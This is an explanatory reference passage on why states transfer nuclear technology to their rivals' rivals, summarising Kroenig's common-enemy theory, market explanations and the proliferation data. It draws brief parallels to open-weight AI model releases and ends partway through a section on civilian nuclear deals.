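# Supplying advanced technology to a rival's rivals: the incentive to proliferate, from nuclear weapons to AI

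## What counts as arming a rival's rival?

A state that cannot match a stronger rival can still weaken it by giving powerful technology to others whom the rival also threatens. Political scientists have studied this mostly through nuclear weapons, because several governments have helped others pursue them since the 1950s and some of the records are now public. The same issue has come up with artificial intelligence (AI), where developers that trail the leaders let anyone download capable models for free.

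In October 1957 France agreed to build Israel a large plutonium-producing reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. The two countries kept the deal secret, above all from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, think that if the United States had known, it would probably have pressed France to stop the work or at least to accept international inspection. American officials found out only in 1960. Israel had assembled its first nuclear devices by the eve of the Six-Day War in 1967, according to Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*.

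France was the *supplier* here, the state or company that passes the technology on, and Israel was the *recipient*. The United States was the *leading power*, the state whose freedom of action or technological advantage the transfer would reduce.

France and Israel, however, had a different enemy in mind. A *common enemy* is a rival of both supplier and recipient, and in 1957 theirs was Egypt. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, contrasts this case with Pakistan's. France was fighting a war in Algeria and saw an Israeli bomb as a check on Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. In Kroenig's view, senior Pakistani officials let nuclear technology go to Iran, Libya and North Korea to create difficulties for the United States. Only transfers like Pakistan's are meant to erode the leading state's dominance.

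The French deal still did the United States some harm. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, links this harm to power projection, the ability to send forces into another state's territory and fight there. A country that can do this almost anywhere loses some freedom to use force whenever another state gets nuclear weapons. Harm to the leading power is therefore poor evidence that the supplier intended it.

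### Forms of transfer

"Arming" covers acts that differ in how much control the supplier keeps. In the table, *retransfer* means the recipient passes the technology to a third party, with or without the supplier's consent.

| Form | Whom can the supplier exclude? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Everyone but the recipient, until retransfer | Equipment only if the recipient agrees; designs never |
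| Sale | As with a gift | As with a gift, though the supplier can hold back fuel, spares and later deliveries |
| Licence to make or use a design | On paper, anyone without a licence | The permission, but not the knowledge |
| Training of staff | Anyone the supplier does not admit | No |
| Stationing weapons under the supplier's own control | Everyone, including the host | Yes |
| Tolerated leakage | Nobody reliably, since the middleman picks the customers | No |
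| Open publication | Nobody | No |

Israel's nuclear programme drew on several of these. The United States gave it a small research reactor, which later came under international inspection. Norway sold it 20 tons of heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium) and obtained a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect. France's foreign minister told the Americans in 1960 that, as a condition of its help, France would receive any plutonium made by the reactor it was helping to build. Yet Cohen and Burr report that Israel never sent spent fuel back and extracted the plutonium at home, which suggests that such a condition works only if the supplier insists on it.

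Licences have the same weakness. Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, forbids military use in its licence terms, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Chinese users put the models to military purposes anyway. (A licence in this sense comes from the owner of the technology. Under an *export control*, a law that restricts sending listed goods or technology abroad, the licence comes from the government.)

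Stationing is the easiest form for a supplier to reverse. The Soviet Union sent nuclear missiles to Cuba with its own crews in 1962 and shipped the missiles home within months.

Leakage is harder to classify, because a government may have intended it. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge parts and a bomb design abroad between 1987 and 2002. If Khan acted alone, this was a security failure. But Kroenig argued that the Pakistani government went along with the transfers and supported them, which would make the state a supplier.

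Open publication of sensitive technology long predates the AI debate. The N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets* describes Soviet scientists presenting detailed fission measurements, until then top secret, to delegates from 72 countries at Geneva in August 1955. Ten years earlier, the United States had published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project that covered the uranium bomb in some detail but included little about the plutonium one. Publishers can choose what to leave out, but they cannot control who reads the rest. Gernot Zippe's 1960 report on centrifuges, for example, later helped Iraqi scientists with theirs.

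### The nuclear terms

A fission bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, and *enrichment* raises that share, nowadays usually in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel as the reactor runs, and *reprocessing* dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium out chemically. Both processes have civilian uses, so a state that buys the equipment can say it is for generating electricity, and sometimes this is true.

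The remaining step is *bomb design*. In a gun-type bomb, a charge fires one piece of uranium into another, forming a mass large enough for a runaway chain reaction. Plutonium will not work this way because it starts to fission too early. Designers have to use implosion, in which shaped explosives surround the plutonium and squeeze it evenly from all sides. This is much harder to get right.

Kroenig uses *sensitive nuclear assistance* to mean state-sponsored help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. France's 1956 agreement to sell Israel a small research reactor would not count because it included no reprocessing plant, but the 1957 package does because it came with a French-designed plant for separating plutonium. Norway's heavy water falls outside the definition, although Israel wanted it for a plutonium-producing reactor. A narrow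 definition makes cases easier to count but leaves out some help that mattered.

### The AI terms

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called *model weights*, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

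An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, but the term is loose because most developers withhold the training data and code. Özcan and colleagues point out that a user cannot rebuild the model from scratch without these. With *API (application programming interface) access*, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off.

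In the table's terms, releasing weights is open publication and API access is closer to stationing. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a released model, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. Openly released models are not obsolete, either. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

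*Compute* means the chips and data centres needed to train or run a model. Unlike weights, chips have to be physically shipped, so governments can try to stop them at the border, as the United States did in October 2022 when it put export controls on the most powerful ones.

*Distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes API access less reversible than it looks. A supplier can close a customer's account, but the customer keeps the answers already collected and can train on them. A closed model can also leak if someone steals its weights, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

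### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Drawings and equipment are only part of what a recipient needs. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing the work or learning it in person from someone who has. Iranian engineers had all the materials for their centrifuges, yet many of the machines destroyed themselves. It took the engineers some time to work out that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to throw the rotors off balance.

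MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, collects cases in which weapons programmes had detailed documents but seemed to gain little from them. Soviet scientists had stolen American plans and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project took. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to everything the first had written down, but its first two tests fizzled. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis finds little evidence that this sped up Pakistan's programme. None of these cases isolates the effect of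 missing know-how. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in those four years, and the Livermore designers were deliberately trying something new. Dennis concludes that missing know-how makes a programme slower and more expensive but does not stop it.

If that is right, training may be worth more to a recipient than blueprints, and it attracts less notice. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programmes sent their own people abroad and brought them home, and almost never hired foreigners for significant work. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

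The barrier also shrinks over time. Dennis recalls that copying DNA in the laboratory once required a technician with "golden hands". Now a machine that anyone can buy does it. Model weights may be an extreme case, because someone who downloads them has the finished product immediately and needs the developer's unwritten skills only to train a successor.

### Other motives, and how to tell them apart

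A supplier may share technology for reasons unrelated to weakening a rival. Profit is the usual guess. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) mentions a newspaper's suggestion that France helped Israel because of commercial ties, but Kroenig's data do not support it. A supplier may also want influence. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes how the United States shared radioisotopes and then reactor technology to win "hearts and minds" in the early Cold War. Or a supplier may want a stronger ally. France upgraded its offer to Israel after the two had fought Egypt together at Suez, under Soviet nuclear threats, which looks like solidarity at least as much as a plan against Nasser. Prestige probably contributed to the Soviet disclosures at Geneva.

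Domestic lobbies, including agencies with their own interests, can also drive a sale. Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute, promoted the heavy-water sale, was ready to be flexible about inspections, and did not keep the Foreign Ministry's leaders informed. A supplier can also have several motives at once. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) finds both commercial strategies and government support behind China's open-weight models.

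Four kinds of evidence help to separate these. One is the choice of recipient. A supplier that wants money sells to whoever pays, while one that wants to hurt a rival favours states the rival threatens and has less reason to supply others. Norway's case looks commercial, because the company that sold Israel the heavy water was also negotiating with Egypt. Refusals are as informative as deliveries but leave fewer traces. The test doesn't work when a supplier publishes to the whole world, because it hasn't chosen a recipient.

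What the supplier charged is easier to misread. A gift is evidence against a motive of immediate profit, but it is equally consistent with friendship, a desire for influence, or malice, and a company may give away a model in the hope of selling services around it. Payment doesn't rule out a strategic motive either. When the American secretary of state asked how Israel was financing Dimona, the French foreign minister replied that he assumed the money came from the United States. Israel was evidently paying, so the deal would look like ordinary business if judged on price alone.

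Statements made privately within a government are better evidence than public ones. Statements made in confidence to another government may be no more reliable. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Dimona was for peaceful purposes and told the Americans much the same in confidence, and both statements were untrue. Records of what the supplier state's officials said to one another would settle more, but governments declassify such papers slowly. In 2015 Cohen and Burr counted more than a hundred American documents from 1960 and 1961 that were still secret, even though the United States was not a party to the deal and was trying to find out about it.

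The last test is whether the help changed when the strategic situation did. If a supplier is helping in order to hurt a rival, the help should fade when the rivalry does, even if the recipient can still pay. Kroenig places the Khan transfers in a period of estrangement between Pakistan and the United States, which fits this motive. The fit is weaker at the start, because in 1987 the two countries were still backing the same side in Afghanistan, and American aid to Pakistan continued until 1990.

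## Why would a state help another acquire a powerful technology?

A country that helps another build nuclear weapons may one day be threatened by them. Kroenig, quoted in Good Authority, thinks governments accept this danger because a new nuclear state is a much bigger problem for some countries than for others. Most scholars had debated whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world as a whole safer or more dangerous. In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, Kroenig (2009) asked which states it hurts, and called this uneven harm the differential effects of proliferation.

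A state counts as strong towards another if it can project power over it, and as weak if it cannot. A state that could not invade Iran, for example, is weak towards Iran, however rich or well armed it is. A regional power can therefore be strong towards its neighbour and weak towards every state farther away.

Kroenig lists five ways in which a new nuclear state costs strong states something:

1. Intervention becomes riskier. A strong state that might have sent troops to protect its interests now has to reckon with a nuclear reply.
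2. Threats lose force. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and few governments would believe a threat to invade a nuclear-armed country.
3. Regional crises can pull strong states in. If the new weapons make a region less stable, the states able to send troops there may end up in the fighting.
4. Opposing the spread takes effort. Diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers who work on the new nuclear state can't work on other things.
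5. Allies become more independent. Strong states gain influence by promising protection, and a country with its own bomb needs that promise less.

A weak state loses little when another state acquires nuclear weapons, because it was never in a position to invade that state or protect it. If the new nuclear state also constrains a stronger rival of the weak state, the weak state gains overall.

The five harms overlap. Deterred intervention and weaker threats are nearly the same harm, and the effort strong states put into stopping proliferation is mainly a response to the other four. How much a strong state loses also depends on whether it wanted to use force in that region. The list leaves out dangers that strong and weak states share. George Michael, reviewing Kroenig's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, points out that nuclear terrorists could strike any country, and that some poor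 states might collapse after losing one or two large cities.

Kroenig argues that a strong state would lose influence if it stopped protecting others, even though it might be glad to shed the burden. American policy in Cold War Europe fits this argument. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that West Germany could not accept complete dependence on the United States because any escalation would have destroyed German territory. American leaders still thought it less risky to protect such allies than to live with several small nuclear powers, and they stationed thousands of troops on allied soil to make their promise of protection believable.

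### Three predictions

If new nuclear weapons mainly constrain states that could otherwise invade, no state should help a country it could invade, because it would lose its advantage over that country. Kroenig therefore predicts that the weaker a supplier is relative to the recipient, the more likely it is to help. He also predicts that suppliers will favour countries with which they share an enemy, because the weapons would then constrain that enemy.

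The remaining prediction concerns superpowers, meaning states that can project power worldwide. New nuclear weapons anywhere constrain them, so they refuse to help other states acquire the weapons and press potential suppliers to refuse too. This pressure works best on governments that rely on a superpower for security and would lose more by antagonising it than they could gain from a transfer. Most suppliers are therefore predicted to be states without such a protector.

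The end of an alliance can therefore leave a state freer to supply technology. Kroenig, quoted in Good Authority, gave the example of North Korea, which no longer had a powerful protector to antagonise after the Soviet Union collapsed. If American protection of allies is now eroding, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues, the same reasoning applies to countries such as Germany and Japan, which have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons. They would still have other reasons not to supply the technology, including their treaty commitments.

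Kroenig used the theory in 2010 to explain why Russia and China were reluctant to join the United States in opposing Iran's nuclear programme. He thought that a nuclear Iran threatened them less than it threatened the United States, and that they might even welcome the limits it would put on American power. Many in Washington instead attributed their reluctance to business interests or a failure to grasp the danger, and assumed that both countries would eventually change their minds. The theory also implies that a state's attitude to proliferation should change as its military reach does. Kroenig suspected that this was already happening in China, whose sensitive nuclear exports had declined as its armed forces modernised.

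The predictions can also conflict. In the 1950s the Soviet Union could have invaded China, which was a reason not to help it, but both had an enemy in the United States, which was a reason to help. Moscow did help, then changed its mind, and by the late 1960s it was considering an attack on China's nuclear arsenal. Kroenig explains the original decision by arguing that Soviet leaders at the time cared most about countering the United States. That is plausible, but an observer could not have used the three predictions to work out in advance which reason would matter more. The historian Alex Wellerstein raises another awkward case, Britain's part in the wartime bomb project. Kroenig's definition of sensitive nuclear assistance excludes it, although the United States more or less accepted that it would lead to a British bomb.

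### Technology, an alliance, or more arms at home

Kroenig's argument is a version of balance-of-power theory, which holds that states try to offset the strength of whoever threatens them. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern proponent, started from the fact that no world government enforces the law between states. Chappell (2021), in *Literature Review*, quotes him as saying that in a conflict "a state has to rely on its own devices". Waltz distinguished between balancing through a state's own efforts, such as building a larger army, and balancing through alliances. Supplying technology is like an alliance because it relies on another state's strength, but the supplier promises nothing. The supplier's own forces don't grow, so it gains only in relative terms, because its rival can do less.

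A weak state that builds ten more warheads is safer from attack, but this often won't stop the leading power from intervening elsewhere. To obstruct it in a distant region, the weak state would need ships and bases there. A nuclear-armed state in that region could obstruct the leading power without the weak state's ships or bases.

*To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) examines why a great power, the patron, gives some weaker partners (clients) weapons, others a defence treaty, and some both. A treaty is a promise to fight later, and breaking it would damage the patron's reputation. When the patron sends arms, it pays at once and shows support without promising to fight. It can also send arms quickly and adjust the amounts from year to year, while a treaty takes time to negotiate and is hard to change.

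A patron's main worry about a treaty is entrapment, or being dragged by its client into a war it does not want. But too little support can also lead to war. Smith argues in *Arms Transfers and the Dynamics of Intervention* that a client afraid of future abandonment may start a war early, while its patron will still join in, and that arms reduce this temptation by making the client less reliant on the patron.

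Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue that a patron's decision depends on whether it shares the client's main enemy and whether the client could already deter or defeat that enemy alone.

| | Client too weak to face its enemy alone | Client strong enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patron and client have the same main enemy | Treaty and substantial arms | Treaty without substantial arms |
| Their interests overlap only partly | Substantial arms, but no unconditional treaty | Neither |

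A patron may stop short of a treaty when it shares only some of another state's security concerns. The United States and Saudi Arabia both worried about Iran's nuclear programme, but Saudi Arabia also worried about Israel, which the United States did not regard as a threat, and they never signed a formal defence treaty. In 2015 five states without such treaties received over 90 per cent of American military financing for foreign governments, while the country's 32 treaty allies received 2 per cent. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues tested their argument on Taiwan and Israel, where strong lobbies and large contracts made domestic politics or commerce a plausible explanation for American support. They concluded that American officials had paid more attention to shared interests and the local military balance. For example, the United States kept supplying arms to Taiwan after ending their alliance in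 1979 to establish relations with China.

Nuclear technology fits this scheme imperfectly. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues assume that the patron wants to preserve the status quo with as few resources as possible. Kroenig's typical supplier is a weaker state that stands to gain from disturbing the status quo. It also could not send an army to defend a distant partner, so its promise of defense would be worth little, and technology may be the most valuable thing it has to offer.

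If relations sour, a patron can reduce arms shipments but cannot take back a bomb design. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note that a client that learns to make advanced weapons may need its patron less. They also think that ordinary arms cannot quickly close the gap with a much stronger enemy. Nuclear weapons are the exception because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a weak state needs only a few to undercut a stronger rival's conventional forces.

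A state has the most reason to transfer a powerful technology to another when the two share an enemy, the supplier wants to stay out of the recipient's other disputes, and neither the supplier's army nor ordinary weapons would protect the recipient from that enemy.

### A decision rule

These considerations fit into a simple rule, which is a summary made for this reference and not a formula from the literature. A transfer pays when

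V + G > H + p × C

V is the value the supplier places on the rival's loss, and G is the payment and influence the supplier gains. H is the harm to the supplier, including any harm from retransfer or from a recipient that later becomes an enemy. The last term is the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by its severity, C.

The numbers below are invented. All three suppliers value the rival's loss equally and would receive the same payment.

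| | Weak, distant supplier | Superpower | Weak supplier under a superpower's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the rival's loss (V) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Payment and influence (G) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm to the supplier (H) | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Expected punishment (p × C) | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
| Benefits against costs | 11 against 5 | 11 against 16 | 11 against 14 |
| Does the transfer pay? | Yes | No | No |

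The superpower has less punishment to fear than the weak supplier, but it holds back because the transfer would take away its own freedom to intervene. If that harm were 2 instead of 15, the transfer's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks by 11 to 3. The protected state would suffer no more direct harm than the weak supplier and runs the same risk of punishment, but it holds back because the punishment could include losing the protection on which its security depends.

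A superpower might still go ahead if it cared enough about its rival, which in the table means a V above 13. Soviet help to China could be such a case, with V high in the 1950s and H rising as the two countries fell out. But anyone free to choose V afterwards can make the rule fit any decision. Kroenig's predictions are easier to prove wrong, because historians can check who could invade whom, who had a common enemy and who had a protector without guessing how much anyone cared.

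### Why not leave it to somebody else?

If several states want the leading power weakened, each gains when that happens, whoever causes it, and each would rather another state took the risk. Sorg discusses the same idea, free riding, in military alliances, where members may rely on a guardian state for protection.

To include it in the rule, let q be the probability that somebody else will supply the recipient anyway. The supplier's decision then matters less to the rival's loss. It also matters less to most of the harm, since a hostile recipient is dangerous whoever armed it. Payment and punishment, however, still depend on the supplier's own act. The condition becomes

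(1 − q) × (V − H) + G > p × C

With the weak supplier's numbers, this is (1 − q) × 6 + 3 > 3, which holds unless another supplier is certain to step in. If the supplier gave the technology away and gained no influence from it, G would be 0, and the transfer would be worthwhile only if q were below one half. Free riding should therefore discourage gifts more than sales. Where many states could supply the technology, those that do should mostly be the ones that get something in return.

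Once the superpower thinks the chance of another supplier stepping in is above roughly 70 per cent, it does better to make the sale itself, because refusing would no longer prevent much harm. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), by the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, describes something like this happening in practice: great powers that can't organise limits on other suppliers may sell nuclear technology themselves to influence what buyers get and how they use it.

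For the most sensitive items, the chance that another country would supply them anyway (q) has often been low. Only a handful of countries could have built Israel a plutonium-separation plant in 1957, and France had no reason to expect any of the others to do it. Recipients also need many different kinds of help. According to Gheorghe, every country that sought the bomb used more than one route to it, so one supplier's contribution doesn't necessarily make another's redundant. When several great powers want to stop a sale, each is also tempted to leave enforcement to the others, which lowers the supplier's risk of punishment.

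### Will the recipient oppose the rival?

In Kroenig's argument, the supplier benefits once the leading power can no longer safely invade the recipient, even if the recipient never attacks the leading power or takes instructions from the supplier. The supplier loses much of that benefit if the recipient and the leading power make peace, because the leading power gives up little by losing the option to invade a friend.

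Nuclear technology may even help the recipient and the leading power reach a settlement. The Carnegie Endowment describes how a state can use the mere capacity to produce nuclear weapons to extract concessions from a stronger one such as the United States. The recipient could therefore give up its weapons programme in return for a good offer from the state the supplier wanted to weaken. The leading power would still be worse off, but probably by less than the supplier had hoped.

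The recipient may also become too bold. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues expect patrons to withhold substantial arms from a client that already outmatches its enemy, since more weapons might encourage it to press its claims. If the client attacks, the enemy may blame the patron and retaliate. A nuclear supplier faces the same problem if the recipient thinks its bomb makes it safe to start smaller wars.

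Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make states cautious, so their gradual spread might bring more peace. Arms Control Wonk's *Proliferation Optimism vs. Pessimism, Revisited* adds a related argument from the same camp, that the bomb isn't much use for conquest. If so, a supplier has less to fear from a recipient that turns hostile, and H falls. The leading power also benefits, because regional wars that might have drawn it in become rarer. But it still loses just as much freedom to intervene, because that loss comes from the same deterrence Waltz described. Even if Waltz is right about the world as a whole, weak states would still have good reason to arm a strong state's enemies.

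The risks of accidents and unintended war that worry pessimists push H up again, especially for suppliers close to the recipient. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (*Security Studies*, 2002) criticises both camps for disputing whether the stabilising or the destabilising effects are stronger while paying less attention to what follows if both are present. For a supplier, the presence of both would mean a more constrained rival in most years and a small chance of catastrophe in any year. A distant supplier can accept this risk more easily than a neighbour can.

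### The case for money

The usual economic explanation is that poor, isolated states will sell anything for hard currency. Kroenig replies that sensitive nuclear sales aren't very profitable. Gheorghe's stronger version of the economic explanation doesn't require a desperate seller. In her account, nuclear suppliers compete above all for market share, and buyers play them off against one another. A buyer with ten potential suppliers can pick four to bid against each other in 210 different ways. Even when a buyer negotiates privately with one supplier, both sides know the buyer could turn to others.

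This kind of competition can spread weapons technology without anyone intending it. A supplier may win the contract by cutting its price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. It may offer a larger reactor, which produces more spent fuel and therefore more plutonium. Or it may relax its conditions, because a seller that insists on peaceful use risks losing the customer to one that doesn't.

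Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, while sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology were largely unrestricted. Two more did so from 1975 to 1990, after the superpowers had begun working together to restrict such sales, and one did so later. The timing fits the idea that these restrictions slowed proliferation, but ten cases are few, and the first seven include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe does not list among the countries that the nuclear market helped. She expects proliferation to be fastest when several great powers compete intensely for security, but by her own dating this never happened in the period she studied.

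Individual cases also support the economic explanation. In his review of Kroenig's book, Michael thinks that money was the main motive for North Korea's help to Syria and a large one for Russia's help to Iran. He also argues that money held the Khan network together, even if Pakistan's government saw some strategic benefit in it.

North Korea is a poor test, though, because both explanations predict that it is a likely supplier. It needs hard currency, but it also can't invade Syria, regards the United States as an enemy and, in Kroenig's view, has no powerful protector to antagonise. A better test is whether a state will sell to a customer it could invade, when no agreement forbids the sale. If market share matters most, the state should sell, whereas Kroenig would expect it to refuse.

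The two explanations may also answer different questions. Gheorghe asks why more nuclear technology changed hands in some decades than in others, and Kroenig asks who supplied whom. Money could play a part in nearly every sale without explaining which states became suppliers, if other states could have earned the same money but refused to sell.

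## Do the data on nuclear assistance support the common-enemy explanation?

A fair test of whether a common enemy makes nuclear assistance more likely has to count the many states that share an enemy and never give each other nuclear technology, not only the examples of states that helped their enemy's enemy. Kroenig attempted such a test in a 2009 article in the *American Political Science Review*, also called *Exporting the Bomb*. He compared states that gave sensitive nuclear assistance with states that could have given it and did not.

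Kroenig's data run from 1951 to 2000. IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the American training programme that supported his doctoral work, defines potential suppliers as the nuclear-armed states and others that had mastered part of the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that prepare uranium for a reactor and deal with it afterwards. Every state without nuclear weapons was a potential recipient. Kroenig looked for what distinguished pairs in which the supplier helped the recipient, such as France and Israel, from pairs in which it didn't, such as France and Argentina.

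Relative power, a common enemy and dependence on a superpower each affected the chance of nuclear help in the direction Kroenig predicted. He found no support for explanations based on economic motives. IGERT gives a more cautious account, in which economics and trade dependence had a small influence and some states did help for money, though not when it undermined their own security. If so, money could have motivated many of the sales, while security would mostly explain which sales governments refused.

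### The recipients and their suppliers

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a companion study of what sensitive nuclear assistance achieved, lists twelve recipients. Kroenig included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it. The last column below, which is not from Kroenig, names the enemy, if any, that supplier and recipient plausibly shared.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Type of help | Common enemy? |
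|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | United States |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | Egypt |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None obvious |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | India, for China only |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None obvious |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None obvious |
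| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None obvious |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None obvious |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | United States, arguably |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None obvious |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | United States, arguably |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | United States, arguably |

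Six suppliers and twelve recipients make fourteen pairs, because Pakistan and Iran each had two suppliers. Three pairs fit the common-enemy explanation well: the Soviet Union and China, France and Israel, and China and Pakistan. Another four fit if China and Pakistan meant to constrain the United States. That motive is doubtful for China's help to Iran, at least at the start, because in 1984 China and the United States were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

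In the other seven pairs, it is hard to name a common enemy that would explain the deal. French sales to Japan, German sales to Brazil and Italian sales to Iraq look more like commerce. France was the supplier in five of the fourteen pairs, and only its help to Israel had an obvious common enemy.

The list gives mixed support to Kroenig's other predictions. The United States doesn't appear as a supplier, and the Soviet Union appears once, as he would expect of superpowers. But West Germany and Italy relied on American protection when they made their sales, and he predicts that such states will hold back. Most of the suppliers could not have invaded their customers. This is weak evidence by itself, because most pairs of states can't invade each other either, and three of the six suppliers (the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan) shared a border with a state they supplied.

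China, Israel and Pakistan, the three recipients that most clearly shared an enemy with their suppliers, are also the only ones on the list that had nuclear weapons by 2000. None of the six countries that had no obvious enemy in common with their suppliers had them by then. The pattern is similar for weapon designs, which Kroenig records going only to Israel, Pakistan and Libya, though he mentions a widespread but unproven suspicion that Pakistan also gave one to Iran and North Korea. A government that wants its customer to have a bomb has a stronger reason to supply a design than a company that is only selling a reprocessing plant. A common enemy may therefore be a better predictor of how much a supplier will help a country get a bomb than of whether it will sell that country anything.

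Kroenig lists Egypt as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing, but elsewhere in the article he describes it as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, and treats its failure to build a bomb as a sign that assistance matters. If the French help counts, Egypt is another recipient that never got the bomb. He also says Iraq and Taiwan received little help, but he counts them the same as other recipients in his statistics. These inconsistencies probably don't inflate his estimates, since counting three unsuccessful states as recipients makes assistance look less effective. But they do weaken his comparison of individual cases, which relies on Egypt having received no help.

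### Does the help lead to a bomb?

A supplier that wants to constrain a rival gains most if the recipient acquires nuclear weapons. *Importing the Bomb* tests whether assistance makes acquisition more likely, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year (5,901 in total). Kroenig dates acquisition to a state's first nuclear explosion or, if it didn't test straight away, to its first deliverable weapon.

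Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in this period. Three of the twelve states that had received sensitive assistance did so, or 25 per cent, compared with six of the roughly 144 other countries, or about 4 per cent. Recipients also differed from other states in wealth, industry and the threats they faced, so Kroenig used a model that adjusts for these differences.

The model estimates a *hazard*, the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. A *hazard ratio* compares this risk between two groups. Kroenig's ratio for assistance is 8.1, so a state that received help had about eight times the yearly risk of an otherwise similar state that received none. He reports this as a 711 per cent increase.

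A risk can remain small even after a large proportional increase. Suppose a state without help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year, and help raises this to about 8 in 1,000. Over 20 years, the state's chance would be roughly 2 per cent without help and 15 per cent with it. Most states that received help would still have no bomb after those 20 years.

Kroenig repeated the analysis on two smaller samples. One contained only the 18 states with weapons programmes. He built the other by *matching*, which pairs each observation of a state that received help with an observation of a similar state that did not. The ranges in this table follow from his published coefficients and standard errors.

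| Sample | Countries | Yearly risk with help, compared with no help | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 156 | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| States with weapons programmes | 18 | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
| Matched observations | 48 | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 times |

In all three samples, nuclear assistance is associated with a higher risk, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the matched sample, Kroenig's coefficient implies a ratio of 12.8, with an interval from 1.7 to 96. That ratio is an increase of about 1,180 per cent, but Kroenig describes it as more than 1,200 per cent. He may have reported the ratio as if it were the increase, though the difference is trivial given the width of the interval.

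Industrial capacity had a stronger influence in the model than assistance. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of states that did not meet both conditions. Six of the nine nuclear states received no sensitive assistance by Kroenig's definition, though three of these, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had the bomb before the first transfer on his list.

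### A larger sample of civilian deals

Fourteen pairs are very few for testing why states supply nuclear technology, but a broader definition of help yields far more cases. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann (2008) coded more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one state promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. These ranged from training scientists to building power stations.

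Fuhrmann's reasoning overlaps with Kroenig's. Civilian nuclear help can strengthen ties with a state that faces the same enemy, and that enemy must consider that the recipient might one day use the technology for weapons. The strategy can therefore work even if the recipient never builds a bomb. Fuhrmann tested this reasoning on about 140,000 observations, each pairing a possible supplier with a possible recipient in a single year.

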